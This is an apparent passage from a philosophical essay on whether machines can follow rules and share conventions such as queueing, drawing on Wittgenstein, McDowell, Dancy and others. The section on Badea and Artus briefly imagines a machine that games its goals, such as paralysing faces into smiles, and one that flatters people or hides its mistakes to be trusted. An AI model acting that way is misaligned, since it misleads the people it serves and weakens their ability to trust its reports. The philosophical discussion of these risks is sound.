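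The reply explains how one customer can be wrong, but it is less convincing about groups. Valentini's villagers, who forgot to queue after hearing about a violent attack, all failed to follow their own norm at once. Lane could answer that they would have agreed on this once somebody pointed it out, so what counts is the judgement they would reach on reflection. But suppose that all the customers in a town overlook people in wheelchairs for a generation, and then one of them notices. That customer would say that those people had always had a turn and that everyone had ignored it. Lane can allow this, because he holds that a response the community finally recognises as appropriate was right all along. But his view also implies that if nobody had ever noticed, those people would not have had a turn.

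### McDowell's answer

Philosophers still disagree about what Wittgenstein thought. Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, describe the lesson of these passages as "far from settled". John McDowell argues in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) that Kripke overlooks what Wittgenstein says after stating the paradox that any action can fit a rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein goes on to say that this shows there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people display it in what they call following the rule or breaking it. On McDowell's reading, people look for rails that fix how a rule applies, or for a majority to decide it, only because they assume that understanding a rule means interpreting it.

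McDowell holds that right and wrong are part of the practice of queueing from the start. On his view, you can't construct correctness by describing how people's bodies move around a shop and counting how many move alike. People who have grown up with queues see, without inferring it, that the end of the line is the place to go. They also understand what the others are doing, beyond noticing that their outward behaviour matches.

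Celano, who follows McDowell's reading, calls a practice of this kind a "normative fact", something between a rule and a regularity. One of his examples is the front crawl. The correct stroke isn't a list of instructions, since someone could learn the whole list and still be unable to swim, and it isn't just whatever swimmers do, since a swimmer can do it badly.

This is also why Wittgenstein doesn't think we are always in doubt. You can imagine a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door every morning without doubting that the pavement is outside yours. He says a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise arise, not every imaginable one.

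McDowell handles the town that overlooks wheelchairs better than Kripke does, because on his view "Those who came first go first" applied to the people in wheelchairs all along, whether or not anyone noticed. But he doesn't explain what a rule requires in other terms. If you ask what makes 1002 the right number to write after 1000, he can only say that adding 2 requires it, and he regards the demand for anything more as the original mistake. On this view, there is no neutral test for whether a robot is really queueing, and the best available judges are people who already know how to queue.

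### What it means to follow a rule blindly

These arguments seem at first to support the view that a machine can follow rules. Wittgenstein says that when he runs out of reasons for going on as he does, he follows the rule blindly. If people can't ultimately justify writing 1002 after 1000, we can hardly disqualify a machine because it can't either. Celano likewise argues that people follow some conventions without any reasoning, explicit or tacit. He borrows John Searle's example of a skier who practises until the body takes over and the instructions no longer matter, rather than memorising them better and better.

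A rule can need two kinds of justification. One is a reason why something counts as following the rule, such as why the end of the line is here and not by the door. The other is a reason for *having* the rule, such as that queueing is fair and lets people get served without a scuffle. Wittgenstein's argument shows that everyone eventually runs out of reasons of the first kind and can say only that this is what we do. But many people have reasons of the second kind and can explain them, while the mere conformer has none. So the argument removes one objection to the machine, but it doesn't show that knowing the point of a queue is unnecessary.

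Following a rule blindly is different from merely behaving regularly. A shopper who joins a line without thinking can still stand in the wrong place, and she will usually move if someone tells her so. On both Kripke's and McDowell's accounts, her automatic behaviour counts as following a rule because she takes part in a practice in which such corrections make sense. A machine might behave just as automatically without taking part in any such practice.

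### Can a program contain the rule?

Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, argue that a machine's code doesn't settle which rule it follows. An engineer might object that a machine, unlike a person, has a rule we can read because somebody wrote it in code. But programmers have to follow the rules of the programming language, so the same question arises about them. A real computer can also have faulty parts, so its output can't define what the program was supposed to do. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about machines whose parts may bend or melt.

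Seo and Thorson think a computer can represent moral rules. They treat a rule as a procedure that links a description of a situation to something that ought to come about, with blanks to fill in on both sides. Their example is the rule that you shouldn't take goods out of a shop without paying. To apply it, an agent must first work out whether it is in a shop, which requires another rule, usually one for matching patterns. They describe the result as "rules all the way down".

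This sounds like Wittgenstein's regress, except that a program stops. The matching succeeds or fails, and then the machine acts. But stopping doesn't show that the machine has the right rule, since a robot running the twenty-person rule would also finish its computation and walk to the front. Seo and Thorson accept that being able in principle to write a moral rule in code is very different from knowing that you have done so.

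They therefore distinguish *rule-governed* behaviour, like the fall of a rock, from *rule-following*, which an agent has to learn and can get wrong by other people's standards. Nobody learns to take a free throw in basketball just by reading the rules, because players also need others to coach and correct them. Seo and Thorson considered two language models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C, which had both learnt to predict text from a fixed body of writing. They concluded that both models' behaviour was rule-governed, but that neither had learnt by taking part in a community whose members could question and correct it.

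They also claim that you can't tell whether a system follows rules by examining it at a single moment, because this depends on how it developed in contact with its surroundings. Suppose a robot spends a year in shops where customers correct it, and its maker then copies its software into a second robot. The two behave identically, but oddly, only the first has the history that this view requires for rule-following. It seems more plausible that rule-following depends on whether customers can correct a robot from now on, with the past as evidence of how well it responds.

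### Badea and Artus on values

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, use Wittgenstein's regress to warn designers that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of readings, so an inventive machine may find one that isn't incorrect but that we would never approve of. They call this the interpretation problem. They borrow the example of a machine that tries to make people happy by paralysing their faces into smiles. Designers can add prohibitions, but these are also rules and have the same problem. They think the risk grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so a program that only plays chess is safer than one that also negotiates contracts.

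Badea and Artus illustrate the problem with the "flying wedge", a tactic invented by American football players, who linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull and left little room for skill, which the rules had never mentioned. Badea and Artus conclude that values outside the rules guide how people interpret them, and that people sometimes find out what they value only when a new tactic threatens it.

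The footballers' case differs somewhat from that of the pupil who writes 1004, because the footballers understood the rules and found a move that the rules allowed. Likewise, a shopper who pays a boy to hold a place in line hasn't misunderstood "wait your turn", though the others may decide to change the rule to forbid this. But a robot that walks to the front because there are twenty-five people in line has misunderstood the rule and needs more training.

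Badea and Artus's remedy is to give the machine values, such as honesty, that take priority over its practical goals. Designers would build these values into the machine's reasoning, watch how it behaves and keep adjusting it, rather than try to define the values exhaustively. Badea and Artus call this principle "show, not tell". Some values would be *relational*, such as being trusted, which depends on what particular people think of the machine. They see the vagueness of values as an advantage, because it lets the machine improvise while keeping a recognisable character.

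Much of this restarts the regress, because "honesty" needs applying to new cases just as "turn" does, and a ranking of values is itself a rule. A machine with the goal of being trusted might learn to flatter people or hide its mistakes, which is the same kind of failure as the paralysed smile. Badea and Artus say that any further rule will need interpreting, and concede that programmers still have to represent the values in some structure.

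The continual adjustment is more promising. If people who know the practice keep correcting the machine, as the teacher corrects the pupil, the designers don't need to find words that settle every case in advance. This can't guarantee success, because any finite set of corrections also fits many rules, but human teaching has the same limitation and usually works. The remedy therefore answers the regress only to the extent that it relies on training rather than on a list of values.

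### Does learning from text and feedback count as initiation?

Seo and Thorson's verdict on GPT-3 may not hold for later systems. Developers now commonly train a language model on human writing, then use people's ratings of its answers to train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Users can also correct it in conversation. The question is whether this training and correction initiate the model into human practices, as an upbringing initiates a child.

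Wittgenstein's description of training gives some support to the view that training can bring a model into a shared practice. He often uses the German word *Abrichtung*, which usually refers to training animals. The pupil gets examples, practice and correction, and doesn't have to understand the reasons first, because he needs some training before he can understand reasons at all. Human writing contains many corrections as well as statements of rules. People complain in print about queue-jumpers, apologise, make excuses and argue about whether someone who left the line may come back. A model trained on this material learns from corrections made to other people, and human raters then correct the model itself. One could object that the raters reward only what seems right to *them*, but the same is true of parents.

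By contrast, Seo and Thorson distinguish learning to imitate a fixed body of text from using sentences in real situations where others can query them. A model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of queues without ever taking part in one. The people who rate its answers may also come from outside the community that later uses it. Raters in Britain and Italy could disagree about whether to queue for a bus, and the average of their ratings might not match the practice in either country. If the developers fix the model's parameters after training, a customer's correction may be lost when the conversation ends, while the practice continues to change.

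Some of these obstacles depend on design. A robot could work in one town, remember what customers tell it and adjust when the local custom changes. It is harder to know whether it would continue a practice in the ways that come naturally to people. The example of the pupil shows that training works only on someone who already tends to react as the teacher does. Children mostly have such tendencies because they are human. A model gets its tendencies from its architecture and training, so they may be close to ours in familiar cases but different elsewhere. Its trainers can find these differences only by testing it on new cases, and they can't test every case.

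A child who learns to queue also gains the standing to tell others to go to the back and to argue about whether someone has lost their place. Raters correct a model, but the model has no comparable standing to correct them. Someone who thinks training initiates a model into the practice could reply that small children also lack this standing at first and acquire it gradually, so initiation comes in degrees. On that view, text and feedback do initiate a model, but only partly, and to complete the process it would have to correct others as well as be corrected.

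Seo and Thorson think that a machine could one day do this, but they warn that such machines might soon dominate the community's discussions, because developers could copy them cheaply and they could reason much faster than people. If the community's agreement determines what counts as waiting your turn, as Kripke and Lane hold, enough robots following the twenty-person rule could make that rule correct.

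## The view that morality cannot be captured in rules

Wittgenstein's example of the pupil raises a doubt about every rule, even the rule for adding two, whereas moral particularists have a doubt specifically about moral rules. Suppose everyone in a shop agrees on what "those who came first go first" means and applies it without hesitation. Particularists think that applying it will still sometimes be wrong, and that the same is true of any longer or more careful rule. They think morality isn't *codifiable*, meaning that no finite set of rules gives the right answer in every case. If they are right, an agent that has only rules will eventually do wrong, however good its rules are.

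The British philosopher W. D. Ross held a moderate version of this view in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that Ross thought certain kinds of act, such as showing gratitude, always have something in their favour. But he didn't think anyone could usefully state exceptionless rules for what to do once all the duties in a case have been identified. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further and denies that a moral consideration has to count the same way in every case.

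### Dancy's borrowed book

Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then find out that he stole it from a library. Borrowing something from someone is normally a reason to give it back to them, but Dancy thinks that here it gives you no reason to return the book to your friend. He also thinks that when a father hurts his daughter while taking a pin out of her heel, the pain doesn't count against what the father does. Nate Jackson (2016) retells both examples in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*.

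The book is a better example than the pin. Jackson adds that a painless way of removing the pin would have been preferable, which suggests that the pain does count against the act but is outweighed by the need to remove the pin. The book is harder to explain this way. When the woman with the choking child runs to the front of the queue at the pharmacy, the people she passes still have a claim to their turn, and she might thank them or explain herself afterwards. But you don't owe your friend an apology for taking the book to the library instead of to him.

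Dancy generalises from such cases to *holism about reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. Holism is only the claim that features can vary in this way, so it is consistent with some features counting the same way every time.

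Queues fit Dancy's view well. If a woman arrived before you, that is a reason to let her go first at the baker's, but it may be no reason at all at the bar. In his terms, then, the scope of a convention is the range of situations in which certain facts count as reasons.

### Favourers and enablers

Holism needs a distinction between a reason and the conditions under which it is a reason. Suppose you promised to meet a friend at noon. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy says that the promise *favours* going. You also gave it freely and are able to get there. Neither fact favours going, since you could get to plenty of places you have no reason to visit. They are *enablers*, which allow the promise to count as a reason. A *disabler*, such as the theft of the book, stops a feature from counting as one. Other conditions only make a reason stronger or weaker, as when a gloomy mood gives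 you more reason to tell a joke.

At the baker's, the fact that the woman arrived first is a reason to let her go first. The custom of queuing there is an enabler, because if it ended, her arriving first might no longer matter.

Some philosophers reply that Dancy has described the reason too briefly. They say the full reason for returning the book was that you borrowed it from someone who was entitled to lend it, and that this reason counts the same way everywhere. One worry is that if every condition is part of the reason, the same reason will rarely occur twice, and people will hardly ever act for it because they don't have all of it in mind. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to someone building a robot, because the robot has to take the lender's right to the book into account whether that right is part of the reason or an enabler.

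### McDowell on virtue

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell reaches a similar conclusion by considering the character of a good person. He thinks of a virtue such as kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind woman can tell that one grieving colleague wants company and another wants to be left alone. McDowell argues that if she tried to write down everything she knows about kindness as rules, however carefully, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because the rules never fully expressed what she thought.

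According to McDowell, a virtuous person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One might object that if she acts consistently, she must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. McDowell replies that a formula alone doesn't explain how people continue a series correctly even when they are just adding two, so we shouldn't demand that a formula explain kindness.

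This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a machine will get moral cases wrong. If the argument applies to adding two, it applies to every concept, and pocket calculators add correctly. The case against rule-following machines has to rest on McDowell's other claim, that any moral code eventually gives a wrong answer. He says an unprejudiced person will find this obvious, but he doesn't prove it. Being able to see the right moral answer at once doesn't prove it either, because fluent speakers can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules.

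### A robot with a list of rules

A robot that follows the rule "return what you borrow to whoever lent it to you" will return a stolen book to the thief who lent it. Its programmer can add "unless the lender stole it", but this exception gives the wrong result if the library later lets the thief keep the book and he asks for it back. Similarly, a robot that lets the person at the front of a queue go first needs an exception for people who pushed in. But someone who reached the front because everyone he passed waved him ahead should keep his place.

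In these cases the robot applies its rules exactly as its programmer meant them, whereas a robot that walked to the front whenever twenty-five people were waiting would have misunderstood them. Each new exception deals with the case that prompted it, but particularists predict that the programmer will never finish adding exceptions.

Particularists also claim that rules don't make acts right or wrong, even when the rules give the correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses someone who kills an attacker to save their own life. A defender of principles can amend "killing is wrong" to allow for self-defence, but a particularist will say that the features of the case, not the amended principle, determine whether the killing is wrong. This disagreement is about what explains an act's rightness or wrongness, so it gives no reason to expect a robot with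 the amended rule to behave badly.

Even if rules can't settle every moral question, some rules may have no exceptions. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Elizabeth Anscombe denied that principles settle every ethical question, yet was not a particularist. She thought that some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are always wrong. A robot could therefore have a few absolute prohibitions even if no list of rules could cover everything it ought to do.

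### Getting holism from fixed rules

Dancy treats holism as a reason to doubt that morality depends on principles. The philosopher John Horty examines this inference in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), using default logic, which computer scientists developed for programs that draw conclusions they may later withdraw. In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts may no longer follow when you add more. For example, if you hear that Tweety is a bird, you can conclude that Tweety flies, and then withdraw that conclusion when you hear that Tweety is a penguin.

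A *default* links a condition to a conclusion that normally goes with it. One default can also remove another, and two defaults are enough to reproduce Dancy's example:

1. If you borrowed a book from someone, return it to them.
2. If that person stole the book, default 1 doesn't apply.

You decide which defaults to act on by finding a *stable* set. Suppose you provisionally accept some of the defaults. A default is then active if its condition holds and nothing you have accepted removes it. The set is stable if it contains all the active defaults and no others. (Horty's full definition also covers defaults with conflicting conclusions.) If you borrowed the book and your friend stole it, there are four sets to check.

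| Defaults you accept | Defaults that are then active | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 2 | No |
| Only 1 | 1 and 2 | No |
| Only 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | No |

Only the third set is stable, and it doesn't contain default 1, so the borrowing is no reason to return the book to your friend. If he didn't steal it, the condition of default 2 fails and the only stable set contains default 1, so the borrowing is a reason. The two defaults are the same in both cases, but the same fact is a reason in only one of them, as holists claim can happen.

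We can add a third default, that if the library has let your friend keep the book, default 2 doesn't apply. The stable set then contains defaults 1 and 3, and the borrowing counts again. Horty's system can also represent an outweighed reason. At the pharmacy, one default favours the customer who came first and another, with higher priority, favours the woman with the choking child. The second wins, but nothing removes the first, so having come first is still a reason. The logic therefore distinguishes a reason that is outweighed from one that doesn't count at all.

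Holism is therefore compatible with principles, and other defenders of principles reach the same conclusion without a formal logic. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of getting it are morally permissible. A principle then determines how the value of happiness varies from case to case.

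Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to cover every case would be "cosmic accidents". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. Their example shows that Dancy needs a further argument, but it doesn't show that morality has such a structure.

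### Does the list of exceptions end?

The particularist can accept Horty's logic, which works out what follows from a list of defaults that someone has to supply, and still say that nobody could finish the list. Your friend may have stolen the book he lent you, borrowed it from someone who now wants it back, or told you to pass it on to his sister when you finished. Each of these conditions can have exceptions of its own.

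Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, argues that a finite mind can't hold enough rules, because almost anything can matter morally in the right context. The colour of your shoelaces usually doesn't matter, but it does if you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date. The day of the week matters if the funeral of a friend who died saving your life is on Tuesday. A list of morally important features would probably include lying and stealing but not the colour of shoelaces.

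The obvious reply is that the shoelaces matter only because of the promise. Tsu objects that a person who took the promise seriously would see the shoelaces as important too. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the person needs a separate rule about shoelaces. "Do what you promised" leaves open what was promised, so one finite rule covers endlessly many promises, just as one formula covers endlessly many numbers. Tsu also points out that someone committed to keeping promises may be too tired to notice the shoelaces. This shows that having a rule doesn't guarantee applying it, but a tired particularist could overlook them as well.

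The stolen book is a harder case, because the exceptions don't all come from filling in one blank. A programmer could try to cover them with a short clause such as "unless the lender has no right to the book". But the robot must then recognise who has a right to what, and particularists will say that this requires the moral judgement the rules were meant to replace. Some philosophers instead propose hedged principles, which hold only in normal conditions.

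Even a finite list of moral rules could be too long to use. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where how each ingredient tastes alone doesn't predict which combinations are good. There are 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, or about 1.07 billion, and imagining one per second would take about 34 years. A robot would face a similar number of combinations if it had to consider 30 moral features that could each change the effect of the others. Stenseke concludes, partly for this reason, that perfect moral machines are impossible. But people have limited time too, so the argument counts equally against perfect moral people. It also leaves open whether a robot could follow a convention such as queueing well enough for people to share it with the robot.

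McKeever and Ridge defend moral principles by arguing that, because people are finite, a wise person can reliably judge new cases only if a finite number of features can be reasons and a finite number of conditions can enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are. If wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances, people can have it without any set of principles that covers every case. This reply also lowers the standard for machines, since a robot that occasionally fails in very strange cases would be no worse than a wise person.

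### Learning right from wrong

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that if particularism were true, nobody could learn what "right" means. In their example, you hear that someone broke a promise, and you think it was wrong. Then you learn that breaking it saved a life, so you decide it was right. Finally you learn that many more people died as a result, and you again think it was wrong. Each new fact changes your verdict, and each fact can be described without moral words.

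Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in ways that we can describe without moral words.
2. People learn these words from a limited number of examples and go on to apply them to new cases.
3. If right acts had nothing in common at that level of description, the examples would give no guidance about new cases.
4. Since people do learn the words, right acts must have a pattern in common.

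Philosophers call this view *shapelessness*. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), a limited defence of it, defines it as the thesis that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. The changing verdicts about the promise don't prove shapelessness, since a single rule about lives lost and saved could produce all of them.

Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that even if we learn moral concepts from examples, it doesn't follow that the examples must be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept. Members of a family, for instance, can look alike without all sharing any one feature, and you can learn to recognise them without being able to say how. Dancy also suggests that artificial neural networks might show how such learning is possible. Such a network starts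 with arbitrary numerical weights and adjusts them until its answers match a set of labelled examples. Its programmer writes a rule for adjusting the weights but no moral rules.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that a network that sorts new cases correctly must have found a pattern. A trained network is a finite set of numbers and a fixed procedure for using them. If a network always gave the right moral answer, morality would in a sense be codifiable, though not in rules that anyone could read. Dancy could deny that those numbers amount to moral principles. Both sides agree that a list pairing every possible situation with a verdict wouldn't be a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The argument from learning therefore makes it plausible that a pattern exists, but not that people could write it down.

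### Guarini's networks

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building small networks that classified acts of killing and letting die. His 2013 paper describes a network with 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit, along with 24 context units that stored the results of earlier steps. In each case, Jack or Jill either killed the other or allowed the other to die. There were also six possible motives, such as revenge, and eight possible consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network received each case one phrase at a time. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, then tested it on 267 others.

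One group of cases came from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and compared this with abortion after rape. Guarini labelled *allowing* someone to die to escape an imposed burden permissible, and *killing* someone for the same purpose impermissible. The network classified all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases of each kind as he intended.

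He then examined how the network had done this. It classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill", which was new to it, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with an input that was also new to the network, and kept only the escape from an imposed burden, it classified the case as permissible. This suggested that killing counted against an act, escaping a burden counted in its favour, and the killing outweighed the escape when both were present.

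The hidden units gave further evidence. Each case produced a pattern of 24 numbers, which Guarini treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. He then measured its distance from groups of other cases, allowing for how widely each group is spread in different directions. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, though the network finally classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that the two features pulled against each other in both the hidden units and the final answer, each in the same direction both times but with different strengths. If the network had treated killing to escape a burden as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why this case was so close to the permissible ones.

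Guarini concludes that *contributory standards* describe the network better than strong forms of holism. A contributory standard specifies which way a feature counts but allows its strength to vary. He also argues that if features had no usual direction, a learner would have to store each case separately and couldn't classify new ones. Dancy can accept this argument, because his holism allows features to have a default direction that context can reverse or cancel.

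Guarini therefore argues against Dancy with a different case, in which a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another by badly wounding him, and in a third by asking him to make an effort. The killing seems morally more like the wounding than like the request. This is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act even when saving the others outweighs it. If saving them cancelled the badness of killing, the killing should seem much more like the request.

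The cave case shows that killing still counts against an action in one case where it might seem not to, but it doesn't show that every feature always counts in the same direction. Guarini also requires the conditions that enable or disable a feature to be *surveyable*. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he defines a surveyable standard as one with restricted length and complexity. If the exceptions to "return what you borrow" are too long or complex a list for people to use, his argument doesn't supply a usable standard for borrowing.

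Guarini calls his analysis of these early experiments preliminary. The network handled only eighteen phrases and learnt from labels he had chosen. If his judgements followed a pattern, the network could find it whether or not morality has one. Later researchers have used larger sets of human judgements. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. It matched people's answers with 77% accuracy, but those answers may be wrong.

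### Rules, training and machines

Particularism is a much stronger objection to a machine that applies a fixed list of stated rules than to one that learns from cases. Dancy drew on neural networks to support particularism, and a particularist who thinks people learn to judge without principles can't reject a trained network just because it has none. This holds even though the network runs on a computer program, because the program's rules specify how to multiply and add numbers, not how to follow moral conventions such as taking turns.

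Particularists can still doubt that a given network has learnt the right thing. A network trained only on shop queues where nobody pushed in might learn that whoever is at the front should always be served next, and so go wrong the first time somebody pushes in. McDowell would add that people acquire their moral sensitivity through upbringing, and that matching their verdicts on a test wouldn't be enough to show that a machine has it. These doubts concern what a machine has learnt and how, so they don't show that machines in general can't have this sensitivity.

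Selim Berker objects that particularists can't explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act. The phrase normally suggests that the reason affects the verdict in some regular way, but particularists deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine. If Berker is right, a particularist who examined a trained network would have trouble saying even what it would mean for the network to treat the woman's early arrival as a reason.

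### Can a particularist join a queue?

A particularist can accept conventions. They can say that the convention at the baker's is one of the facts that matter there, because it enables early arrival to count as a reason. On this view, the rule "those who came first go first" describes what people there do and expect. It is usually a good guide, but it doesn't by itself settle what you should do in every case.

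A convention helps people only if they can predict each other. In the queueing game, you do better by queueing only if the chance that the other customer queues is above 3/5. Suppose all the customers are particularists who queue unless they judge a case to be special, and that from your point of view each makes that judgment with probability *s*. The chance that another customer queues is then 1 − *s*, so you do better by queueing only if *s* is below 2/5. If customers made exceptions more often than that, and you couldn't tell when, the queue would collapse even if each of them had judged well. A sensible particularist therefore has a reason to treat most cases as ordinary and to make exceptions mainly where the others can see why.

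Ordinary customers have to be able to check a queue's conditions, so a robot might learn what the queue requires on an ordinary day even if morality as a whole can't be captured in rules. Particularism gives more reason to worry about exceptions and new kinds of case, where a robot that has learnt only the convention has nothing else to guide it.

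## The view that sharing a convention requires responding to its reasons

On the most demanding of the four views, a robot that has learnt when and where to queue still doesn't share the convention, because it doesn't respond to the reasons people have for queueing. But "responding to reasons" can mean several things, as three imaginary customers at a baker's show. An economist can explain why queues are fair, but she would push in if her employer weren't standing behind her. A boy waits because he sees that the old man in front of him got there first, though he couldn't explain why that matters. A tourist doesn't know why people here queue, but when a woman tells him he has gone ahead of her, he apologises and moves back.

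The economist understands why the convention holds, the boy acts for the reason behind it, and the tourist is accountable to the others for keeping it. A philosopher who denies that machines respond to reasons may be denying any of these. An argument about understanding, for example, may not bear on who can complain to whom when someone breaks the convention.

### Understanding why people queue

The philosopher Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, and Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses her list to spell out what a moral agent has to understand. Suppose it is wrong to walk to the front at the baker's because the people in line have waited, relying on everyone to take turns. On Hills's account, you understand why it is wrong if you can:

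1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in your own words;
3. work out that it is wrong from the fact that people have waited and relied on turns;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar fact in a similar case;
5. give the right explanation when someone tells you that it is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

Someone who had memorised one sentence about one bakery could fake much of this. The fourth and sixth abilities, which are what it takes to extend a convention, are harder to fake because they need a new case. At a clinic where patients sit on scattered chairs, there is no line, but a person who understands queues will see that it still matters who arrived first, and can say why.

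Paulina Sliwa objects that an account like Hills's confuses moral understanding with the ability to put it into words. She thinks moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, and people often know that something is wrong without being able to say why. The boy at the baker's may meet Sliwa's standard but not Hills's. The reverse might be true of a program that writes fluent explanations, so it matters which standard an argument about machines uses.

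Semler argues that none of Hills's six abilities requires phenomenal consciousness, which an entity has if there is something it is like to be that entity. Carissa Véliz disagrees. She thinks a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that people regularly understand the moral importance of things they haven't felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can know that it's wrong to harm an octopus without being able to imagine what the octopus feels.

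All the people in these examples are conscious, so Véliz can say that their own feelings let them understand the rest. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, but she thinks her opponents must explain why a little feeling should make the difference. Conventions help her case because, if Valentini is right about the borrowed grill, the family did wrong although nobody suffered, and knowing what pain is like wouldn't help anyone see why.

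Understanding in Hills's sense is too much to require of everyone who shares a convention, whoever is right about consciousness. Small children complain when somebody pushes into a queue, years before they could explain how turns work in a clinic waiting room.

### Practical wisdom and nice teenagers

Groff and Symons set a higher standard in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* Aristotle distinguished good character, which means reliably having the right feelings and wanting to act well, from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to tell what to do in a particular situation. Full moral virtue requires both. Groff and Symons illustrate the difference with Rosalind Hursthouse's comparison between a morally mature adult and a nice adolescent, who means well but can't yet tell what each unusual situation calls for.

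Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on enough good decisions could behave as well as a nice teenager, but they deny that it could become wise. A wise person knows when to break a rule and what to do instead, and can judge whether honesty or kindness should come first when the truth would hurt someone. They say that the only rule that covers every such case is to do what the wise person would do, and that no programmer can turn that rule into code. They think training doesn't help either, because a trained system can only act on probabilities derived from its examples or on rules that its trainers used.

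The point about code resembles McDowell's argument about kindness and has the same weakness, since a trained network doesn't need a written list. The point about training could also apply to people, who become wise through a finite number of experiences too. Groff and Symons answer that practical wisdom is a power that doesn't reduce to any kind of regular sequence, and they acknowledge that this commits them to a particular metaphysics. A reader who thinks brains also work by regular processes will want to know why a brain can be wise and a network can't. Groff and Symons's main example of a trained system is a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that followed a set of rules but couldn't decide between them when they conflicted. That is weak evidence of what later systems can do.

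Even if Groff and Symons are right, nice teenagers share conventions. Everyone would agree that a polite fifteen-year-old in a queue is really taking part in it. The teenager lacks the judgement to be left in charge of hard cases, such as the decisions in combat and medicine that Groff and Symons give as examples of where a teenager's morality would be insufficient. Their argument is a reason not to let a robot decide alone which of two sick customers the pharmacist should see first, but it gives no reason to think that the robot can't share the convention of queuing on an ordinary day.

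### The shopkeeper and Huckleberry Finn

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. The shopkeeper may fully understand why it is wrong to cheat a child, but that isn't his reason for being honest.

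Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses someone with the opposite combination. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy with a weak will. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the river. He never puts this into words, but Jim's personhood moves him to help and is also what makes helping right. Arpaly therefore thinks Huck deserves praise. By Hills's tests, he understands nothing about the matter, since he would give the wrong answer if asked whether he should help.

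Acting for the right reason doesn't require being able to state it, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that machines can't act for reasons at all. Philosophers have two main accounts of acting for a reason. On one, you act because of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On the other, you take some fact to count in favour of the action, which requires an attitude something like a belief, or at least that the fact strikes you as important when you think about what to do. Purves and his colleagues hold that a computer has neither beliefs and desires nor the attitude of taking something as a reason, so it can't act for the *right* reason, however good its choices are.

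Purves and colleagues write about autonomous weapons, and they use two human soldiers to explain why this matters. One is a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who attacks only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by the harm he does. Most of us would object to sending either man to fight, even if he never broke a rule, and Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They consider this objection serious but not decisive, since it could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people do.

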